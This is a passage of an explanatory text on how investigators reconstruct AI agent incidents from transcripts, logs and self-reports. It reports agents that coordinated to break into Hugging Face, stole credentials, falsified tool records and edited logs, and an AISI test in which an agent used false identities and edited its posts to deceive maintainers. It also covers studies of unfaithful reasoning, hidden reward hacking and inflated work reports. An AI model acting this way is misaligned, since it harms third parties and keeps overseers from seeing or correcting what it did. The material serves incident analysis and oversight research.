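An AI agent combines a language model, which only produces text, with ordinary software that acts on the text. To run a program or open a web page, the model writes a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format. The software carries out the request and returns the output, called the *tool result*, which the model reads before writing more. A *transcript* records the whole sequence.

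| Part of the transcript | Who or what writes it | What it shows if nobody has altered it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The developer or user | The task the agent received |
| Written reasoning | The model | What the model wrote before it acted |
| Tool call | The model | The action the model requested |
| Tool result | The software that runs the tools | The output the model received |
| Start and end times | The system that stores the transcript | Roughly when the agent was running |

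The reasoning and tool calls in a transcript are the agent's self-reports. A tool call, like the delivery robot's "command: full stop", records a request and not its effect. The tool result comes from other software, so it can reveal that the agent misdescribed what it did. But that software often runs on a machine the agent is using, and an agent that takes over the machine may control the results too. An investigator who wants an independent record has to look elsewhere, such as in the logs of a server the agent contacted.

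### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved this way. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found they could leave messages in a software store they all used, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on its servers and copied private data.

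METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. In their written reasoning, agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them if they had cheated. They hoped to find out from Hugging Face how this scorer worked. OpenAI did not check the transcripts in this way.

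### How two companies matched their records

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own security monitoring. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew AI agents were responsible but not which model they used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's transcripts recorded the attack in detail, but the company had not yet connected them with the break-in. It had also received earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using the software store as a message board. The staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff took the store offline and replaced it, and testing resumed two days later.

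On 19 July, unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert that led to the discovery. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's software store. This is strong evidence that the two companies were investigating the same incident, because each had found the same details in records the other did not control.

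Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on 27 July, covering about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Schneier (2026) quotes it at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Hugging Face recovered most of the detail from the agents' own logs, which were on an outside computer that the agents had taken over as a base, and checked it against logs from its own platform.

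The platform's logs could confirm what reached Hugging Face's servers, but they were less useful for establishing motive. Hugging Face inferred that "the agent" wanted to steal the solutions to its test. In the transcripts, METR instead saw hundreds of agents that mostly wanted information about the scorer.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the transcripts at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice as they raised questions about the data.

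| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them | Share of the agents' activity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Signs of known steps in the attack | Unknown at the time |
| 5 and 6 August | The same 285 or so | The same | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | Mainly a text search for the message board's name | A bit over 90% |

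The investigators also had a copy of the message board, which contained 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. After the fragments were reassembled, there were about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages.

Messages on the board were full of abbreviations and hard to understand out of context, and each transcript covered only one agent, so the investigators traced messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. When an agent read a message and then changed what it was doing, they could follow the influence of one agent on another. They found, for instance, that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from a single coordinating agent, either directly or through other agents.

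They reconstructed the start of the attack in the same way. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next day, it found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. Another agent repeated this and posted the result, and hundreds of others then stopped what they were doing to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board took part.

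### Testing whether transcripts were missing

The investigators could also use the message board to check OpenAI's selection of transcripts. If OpenAI had left out an agent that posted on the board, the agent's messages would still be there, but none of the selected transcripts would contain the action that wrote them.

On the second visit, the investigators sampled 100 messages, 15 of which concerned the attack. They could trace only three of these to a transcript, and a later search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them. This showed that most of the relevant transcripts were missing, and OpenAI supplied the larger set.

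On the third visit, the investigators repeated the test with a new sample of 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to an agent in the set but not to a particular action, and could not trace the last one. (The detailed breakdown in METR's appendix adds up to 101.) They concluded from these results that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board.

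That is slightly more than the sample can establish. Suppose that a fraction q of all messages came from agents outside the set. The chance of finding at most one such message in a sample of 100 is

(1 − q)¹⁰⁰ + 100q(1 − q)⁹⁹.

This is 5% when q is about 4.7%, so the sample supports a figure of just over 95%. An AI model did the tracing and may also have made some false matches.

The test could not detect agents that never used the board. The search that produced the larger set would also have missed them, but the earlier set might include some because OpenAI had selected it by signs of the attack. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, for example by sharing files on outside services. The investigators' scans suggested that this was a small minority of the communication.

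### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those in the time available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for example in a reply from a website. They then estimated the times in between by assuming that every entry took equally long. If an agent saw the time t₁ and then, n entries later, the time t₂, the estimate for the k-th entry after t₁ is

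t = t₁ + (k / n) × (t₂ − t₁).

Suppose an agent saw the time 14:00 and then, 50 entries later, 14:10. Spacing the entries evenly would put the 20th at 14:04. But if the tenth entry was a program that ran for eight minutes, the true time of the 20th would be nearly 14:09.

To measure such errors, the investigators hid known times one at a time and estimated each from the others. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 90% of the errors were under about a minute, but the worst was around nine hours. These results are probably too favourable because known times tend to cluster, so most trials had another known time nearby. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times that agents had seen were correct to within seconds, and the ten estimated times were correct to within a few minutes.

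This was accurate enough to order events that unfolded over hours, but not to determine which of two agents acted first when their actions were seconds apart. In such cases, as with the delivery robot's modules, the messages between them can sometimes show the order.

### Lost and falsified entries

Many of the transcripts had gaps. An agent's *container*, the isolated computing environment it worked in, sometimes reset to an earlier state. This erased the agent's recent activity from its transcript and working memory, but its messages stayed on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from such a gap. One agent wrote both and later remarked in its reasoning that it could not remember sending messages it saw on the board.

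Using a separate method, the investigators estimated that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Some transcripts also stopped too early. In one case, an agent's message appeared on the board half an hour after its transcript ended, and in another, two hours after. Altogether, the investigators believed they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The 93 exact matches fit this estimate, though a sample of that size is compatible with any share from about 86% to 97%.

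About 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that the agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and they saw no sign of large-scale falsification. They would have expected to find some moderately serious cases before any agent managed to hide its falsification completely. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the same searches, which had missed at least one known case.

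Some agents also edited or deleted log files they could reach. This did not affect the investigation because OpenAI had recorded the transcripts through a separate mechanism.

### What the investigators could conclude

The best-supported finding is that the agents worked together. The evidence comes from the message board and the transcripts of both senders and recipients. Faking all of these records would require very extensive and consistent falsification.

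The daily pattern of the attack has some support from outside OpenAI. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives Hugging Face's count of the agents' actions for each day:

| Date in July | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 3,779 | 1,135 | 7,677 | 3,892 | 1,130 |

Traffic on the message board also peaked on 11 July. This is only a rough check, because Hugging Face counted actions and METR counted messages, many of which had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

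METR's and OpenAI's accounts differ on some details. METR reports that the agent found two working credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI reports 14 working credentials. They may have counted different things. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

The agents' motives are less certain. An AI model reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classed 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' work. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The classifications are also reliable only if the agents' written reasoning reflects their real reasons.

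The transcripts contain more direct evidence that the agents knew the attack was not part of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators scanned all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

There were several things they could not rule out:

- An agent might have falsified records too subtly for anyone to notice, or managed to edit its transcript afterwards.
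- Agents might have changed or deleted messages on the board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrative control of the system that held it. The investigators thought such changes were unlikely, because every attempt they saw had failed.
- Other models might have been responsible for a small part of the activity.

They also could not explain why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. They suspected that something outside the agents had shut them down.

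### OpenAI's control over the evidence

OpenAI held almost everything the investigators saw. The investigators could not search its systems themselves or question the research model, which was no longer available. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the incident.

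The coverage test limited how much OpenAI could leave out unnoticed. To hide an agent that had posted on the board, the company would have had to remove the agent's transcript, its messages and other agents' replies. This was better protection than the plaintiffs in the Tesla case had at first. But the transcripts and the copy of the board both came from OpenAI, and the investigators relied on the company's statement that it had not redacted the transcripts.

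The selection affected what they found, even if OpenAI did not intend to mislead them. After the second visit, they were still unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. It was only on the third visit that they learned agents had falsified tool records. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, their report would have missed the falsification.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. The investigators' private report had more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to be published, so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the others. OpenAI also withheld the number of container resets and much of the method for studying them, so readers cannot check the estimate of 3% to 4%. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

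METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it was also under pressure because a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. This pressure influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but METR stands by its findings.

### An analyst from the same family of suspects

The investigators could not have read all the transcripts themselves. Many contained millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. If the average was 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words per minute would need 100 hours per transcript. Reading 1,300 transcripts would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work.

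The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving humans, and rated the examples they found. Other agents then studied the examples and wrote summaries. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of them.

One agent mistakenly left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The results also depended on how the investigators defined what they were looking for. One search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in altering their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria put the figure at around 50%.

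Sol also tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as "Temporary CI network diagnostics". The first analyst did not clearly state that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

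Because Sol had taken part in the incident, the investigators also had to consider whether it might deliberately protect the other agents. They found no case of it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They used a simple text search to find when each agent joined the message board, so that finding did not depend on Sol's judgement. The figure of 700 attackers and the findings about motives and deception did depend on it, so bias or dishonesty could have distorted them. The claim that no agent alerted a human is especially easy to get wrong, because a single case that Sol overlooked would make it false.

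Hugging Face also used AI to analyze its logs, but with a model that had not taken part in the attack. It first tried leading commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. METR's investigators ran into similar filters, which OpenAI switched off. Repeating some of the analysis with another company's model would have provided a check on Sol, although two models can miss the same things.

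### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

AISI's investigators had far fewer transcripts to examine. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the incident happened while AISI was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from.

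The alert showed that something was wrong, but not what the agent was trying to do. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They stopped all the test runs within an hour of the alert. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans of the transcripts followed by expert analysis. It found 19 actions that went beyond the test, in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

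The agent had created false identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept its code. When someone questioned the change in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under another identity. An investigator with only the edited posts might have been misled, and no network log could have shown that the agent considered returning. But even with the transcripts, AISI found mixed evidence on whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

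AISI had an interest in the result of its investigation because its own test design had helped to cause the incident. GitHub provided some outside confirmation by agreeing that the agents had broken its rules, and AISI planned an independent review with METR.

Network monitoring could run continuously without anyone interpreting what the agents wrote, while the transcripts were useful once staff knew where to look. But the monitoring was not designed for these tests, and the agents' unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alarm. The alarm might have come later or not at all if the agent had not needed Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub.

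AISI therefore also searched its old transcripts for incidents that had not set off an alarm. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned around 40,000 transcripts containing nearly four million messages. It could do this only because it had kept transcripts of tests that seemed uneventful at the time.

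## What an AI model says about its own actions

METR's conclusions about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face depended largely on what the agents had written while they worked. An investigator can get three kinds of self-report from a language model:

| Self-report | When the model writes it | What the model can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Before it acts | The task and the transcript so far |
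| Summary | After the work | Whatever part of the transcript it can still read |
| Later explanation | When someone asks why it acted | The question, and any transcript that comes with it |

Nothing a language model says about its action is a direct readout of the computation that produced the action. The model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through billions of weights, producing a long series of intermediate numbers. Those numbers determine the token, but the transcript keeps only the token. If the model later writes "I did this because", it chooses those words in the same way, with no guarantee that they describe the earlier numbers correctly.

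Written reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, has the closest connection to the action because the model reads it back before acting. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested this connection by cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes to it, then checking whether the answer changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the effect varied substantially from task to task. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues, who examined the numbers models compute internally and found that models often settle on an answer early, then keep writing reasoning that does not affect it.

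Models can also solve increasingly hard problems without writing any reasoning. AISI measured this with mathematics problems rated by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes with no written working, while the best model AISI had tested before reached only about 6 minutes. An agent with this ability could make a fairly complicated decision and leave only the resulting action in its transcript.

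### The hint experiment

Researchers cannot usually tell what caused a model's answer, so they plant a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. The usual measure is

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers.

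Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known early results in 2025, after testing six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so detail was not a sign that an explanation was complete.

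Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. The models answered 498 questions with and without the hints, and switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times (excluding one hint that only reordered the options). An AI judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

The judge's results also varied with the kind of hint. The last column comes from a different check, which searched the reasoning for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three AI judges.

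| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
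| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two checks differ most on the professor's opinion. The word search counted any reference to it, while the single judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on it. A model can mention the professor, give an unrelated argument and arrive at the professor's answer. An investigator reading a transcript faces the same problem, because the reasoning can mention the true cause without presenting it as the cause.

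DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 39% in Anthropic's experiment and 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made the model more likely to mention them. The rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model, so an investigator cannot apply a published rate to a particular incident.

A model's final answers reveal much less than its reasoning does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young searched the reasoning and the answers for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model had given the hinted answer. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, used them in its reasoning in 93% of cases but in none of its 819 answers. The reasoning probably acknowledged hints less often than these figures suggest, because the search counted ordinary words such as "source",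 "pattern" and "evaluation". Even so, an investigator who had only the answers would have missed most of the evidence.

The newest of these experiments, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), covers eleven models. The usual measure doesn't account for models switching answers for reasons other than the hint, so the researchers subtracted a baseline, the rate at which each model gave the hinted answer when there was no hint. All eleven models still followed some simple hints without mentioning them, though some did so about ten times as often as others. With complex hints, which a model has to work through to get an answer, every model except Qwen3.5-122B showed little unmentioned use beyond the baseline.

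This is encouraging for investigators, since planning a serious attack takes more thought than copying an answer. But it helps only while the model needs to write out its reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that this need is shrinking. Most hint experiments also put the hint in the user's message, and *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that the hint's position matters. Agents get much of their information from files, web pages and other agents, so the results of most hint experiments may not apply to them.

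### How Google trained a model to stop mentioning shortcuts

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The penalty was meant to discourage this, but a model could also avoid it by not writing about its reward hacks.

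*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any released model. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

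Suppose that the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, the figures would be:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The model was taking more shortcuts, and four times as many went unmentioned. A count of only the shortcuts it mentioned would have shown a small improvement, and a count of hacking words would have shown a large one. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalize a model's reasoning.

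The accident shows why an investigator should not treat silence as innocence. Suppose there is an even chance that an agent took a shortcut, and that an agent that took none never mentions one. If the reasoning does not mention a shortcut, the chance that the agent took one is then

0.112 / (0.112 + 1) ≈ 10%

for the model at the start of training, and

0.364 / (0.364 + 1) ≈ 27%

for the same model at the end. At the 25% faithfulness rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would be 43%, so silence would tell the investigator very little. As with MySQL's clean error log, the result depends on the rate for the particular system. A transcript does not contain that rate, and it does not show whether anyone penalized the model's reasoning during training. The investigator has to get both from the developer or from tests of the same model.

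### When the reasoning states the motive

A model's written reasoning can be very useful even when it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this reasoning offers an unusual opportunity to look for an AI system's intent to misbehave, though overseers who rely on it will miss some misbehaviour. Baker and colleagues, as summarized by Young, argue that faithful reasoning would have to mirror the model's computation, but an overseer only needs the reasoning to be a good guide to harmful behaviour.

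Several of the results above support this. At the start of Google's training run, the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts. In Young's experiment, the models acknowledged the hint most often when it involved rule-breaking and least often when it appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. Cornish and Rogers, whom Young also cites, found an even greater contrast with DeepSeek-R1, which reported 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The Hugging Face transcripts also contained plain statements that the agents knew they were exceeding their task.

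In an important exception, Chen and colleagues found that a model rewarded in training for exploiting hints came to rely on them but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. A model may not need to deliberate before acting on a habit that training has rewarded. Such habits are also the kind of misbehaviour that developers are most likely to cause by accident.

A model's stated motive is generally better evidence than no statement, but it needs checking. A model can mention an option in its reasoning and then reject it, so the investigator has to find the matching tool call and, if possible, an outside record of its effect.

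In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were poor at deliberately keeping things out of their reasoning. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to. According to 凤凰网, they still had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words, and the tests did not measure how often models do it without instructions.

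A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to why it acted. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that as pretraining makes models better at predicting text, one of its main aims, they also get better at reasoning without writing. Later stages of training can increase their control over what they write. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that some of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening faster than the institute expected. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) holds that other methods cannot yet fully replace written reasoning. A tool log, for example, shows an investigator what an agent did but often fits several motives equally well.

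### Comparing summaries with logs

People who delegate work to an agent often read only its final summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents. The logs come from the software that runs the agent's tools, not from the agent.

The typical session had 59 actions and a summary with four claims. On average, the summary referred to only 9.4% of the actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave the summaries to a language model and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the log. An investigator therefore cannot rebuild the sequence of events from a summary. This doesn't mean the agents were misleading anyone, since a summary has to leave most things out. A thin summary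 was also not much of a warning sign, because sessions whose code a developer later had to correct had summaries almost as complete as the rest.

An omission matters most when the missing facts would change what the reader does next. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) proposes to measure this directly, by comparing the instructions a reader would give from the summary alone with those they would give once the missing facts are restored.

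False claims are a more serious problem. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the records of the work and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not support it, so some of these claims may have been true. The reports came from the same public collection of sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, so the two studies' samples are not independent.

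| Agent's claim | What the records showed | Study |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | It searched the test files but never ran the tests | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich |
| "Pushed changes to remote" | It edited files and checked their status, but pushed nothing | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich |
| "deployed and healthy" | The healthy result was for an older version of the program | Yang and colleagues |
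| "should start normally" | The test used a stand-in for the real service; the program hung when the user tried it | Yang and colleagues |

Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims by type of error. Agents had admitted that each claim was wrong or unsupported after a user challenged it. In 69% of the claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after making real edits and running tests that passed. The delivery robot's "stop complete" was a similar error.

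Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether summaries drift towards the plan that the agent announced at the start. They reduced the plan, the log and the summary to sequences of action types, and measured how much of the summary's sequence appears, in order, in each of the other two. Their index is

share found in the plan − share found in the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but instead reads the file, edits it twice and never runs the tests. Its summary lists an edit and a test run as done. Both actions are in the plan (a share of 1), but only the edit is in the log (a share of 0.5), so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The index tended to be higher in sessions where the agent departed further from its plan.

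Part of this relationship comes from the formula. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, any sequence that fits the plan also fits the log, so the index cannot be above zero. The action types are also coarse enough that running a search can count as the same type as running a test. The finding is plausible, but the individual false claims are stronger evidence that agents report steps they never took.

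Using another model to check the claims helps only if the investigator also checks that model. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich judged 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36%, but their AI checker had accepted 67%. METR's investigators noticed a similar leniency in GPT-5.6 Sol. Better instructions can reduce this leniency. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra caught 60% of unfaithful claims when simply asked to look for them, and 87% when told what kinds of error to check for.

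### Asking the agent why

When someone questions an agent after the event, the agent writes a new answer from whatever text it can still read. It does not have the intermediate numbers computed during the original decision. If a reset has erased part of its transcript, as happened to some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, it can only guess at what it did in the missing part.

A challenge can still be useful if it makes the agent look at the evidence again. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14. When the user asked how, the agent listed the files, found 10 and corrected its report. In another case, an agent claimed to have fixed a database, but the same errors came back. It re-examined its code only after the user complained, and found that the code was discarding every command it should have run. Both corrections are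 credible because anyone could repeat the checks. The cases do not show how often questioning works, because Yang and colleagues chose ones in which the agent had eventually admitted the problem.

Explanations of causes are harder to verify. Of the 339 admitted claims, 25 gave a cause that the evidence had not established. One agent blamed an audio player's silence on a particular component, although none of its tests had isolated that component. An agent could make the same mistake when explaining its own behaviour, and the investigator would have even less to test the explanation against.

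The wording of the question can also influence the answer. Young's experiment included a false hint that the models had chosen a certain answer in an earlier conversation. They switched to that answer in 650 of 5,976 runs (about 11%), usually without acknowledging why in their reasoning. Young did not ask the models to explain past actions, but the result suggests that an agent might also go along with an investigator's mistaken account of what it did. A safer question is "Which log entry shows that the tests ran?", because the investigator can look up the entry instead of trusting the agent's answer.

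## Recorders that law and standards require or propose

An investigator can look up a log entry only if a recorder saved it and nobody has deleted it since. In the car and AI agent cases, companies mostly decided for themselves what to record and how long to keep it. Several laws, standards and proposals would specify both in advance.

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an *ethical black box* for robots in 2017, and Winfield, van Maris and colleagues turned it into a draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). Regulation 157 of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) requires a recorder in cars with automated lane keeping. The EU's AI Act will require logs from AI systems it classes as high-risk. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan recommend what records developers of AI agents should keep.

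| | Ethical black box | UN Regulation 157 | EU AI Act | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft standard | In force | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest | Voluntary proposal |
| What it records | Sensor readings, movements, decisions | Changes of control, manoeuvres, failures, collisions | Events that help to identify risks | Inputs, outputs, reasoning, tool use |
| What triggers a record | A timer or a user's command | Any event on a fixed list | Mostly left open | Every input and output |
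| How long it lasts | Until newer records overwrite it | Until newer entries overwrite it | At least six months | A default period, longer if an investigation needs it |
| Who may read it | Not specified | Whoever national law allows | Provider, deployer and, on request, authorities | Developer and, on request, investigators |
| Independent of the modules it records? | Partly: one-way data and its own clock | Not required | Not required | Partly: separate logs for each component |

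### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka wanted robots to carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a version that also records the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", the part that decides whether an action is acceptable. The paper is too optimistic in claiming that these records would let an investigator discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision, since even the Tempe car's detailed log did not explain why it chose the labels it did.

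The draft standard covers social robots, which are designed to interact with people. This is most of a sample record from a simple wheeled robot:

```
RD                             robot data record
ebbD 2022:04:20                date
ebbT 16:40:20:000              time on the recorder's clock
batL 255                       battery
actV 001:-175.54               left wheel, measured
actV 002:102.09                right wheel, measured
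irSe 005:0.05                  infrared sensor 5
irSe 006:0.23                  infrared sensor 6
irSe 007:0.15                  infrared sensor 7
decC 0020:obstacle detected    decision code and reason
chkS CFA3569A                  checksum
```

The robot is turning left because of an obstacle on its right. The readings from sensors 6 and 7 differ from those of the other six, which are all 0.05, so an investigator can check the decision against the readings it was based on.

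The draft suggests recording movements and short-range sensors every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds, and commands whenever a user gives one. Part of its example looks like this:

```
08:40:24.0   wheels, battery, infrared sensors
08:40:25.0   camera image
08:40:26.0   wheels, battery, infrared sensors
08:40:27.1   user command: Halt
08:40:28.0   wheels, battery, infrared sensors
```

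Later in the example, the user tells the robot to run again. This command comes between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40 but has the same timestamp as "Halt". The timestamp is presumably a copying error, but a real clock fault could look the same. An investigator could spot such a fault from the record's position.

Recording every two seconds is too infrequent for an accident like the delivery robot's. The robot would travel three metres between records, and it hit the bollard 1.55 seconds after the planning module ordered a full stop. A recorder on this schedule might have captured nothing between the order and the collision.

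With more frequent records, the ethical black box could have exposed the delivery robot's faulty braking module. The draft has one field for the motor position the controller demands and another for the position the motor reaches. If a brake received a command but never gripped, the two values would differ, provided that the second came from a sensor and not from the braking module itself. However, both fields are optional, like everything else in a robot data record except its size, times and checksum. The draft requires the time on the robot's own clock, which lets an investigator measure how far that clock differs from the recorder's, but the sample record omits this time.

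The recorder gives less protection against a compromised module. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect how the robot behaves. (Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would break this rule if it consulted its recorder to tell a user why it had done something.) But the recorder stores whatever the robot's controller sends, and may be a program running on that controller. Its checksum is not cryptographic, so an attacker who changed a record could calculate a new checksum.

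New records overwrite the oldest when the storage is full. One recorder in the draft's examples holds 400 records, which would cover about 13 minutes at one record every two seconds. The draft has no rule for locking records after an accident, so a robot that kept running could overwrite the evidence.

Cost is not a strong objection to recording at this rate. The sample camera image takes up 307,200 bytes, so one every ten seconds comes to

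307,200 × 360 ≈ 111 million bytes per hour,

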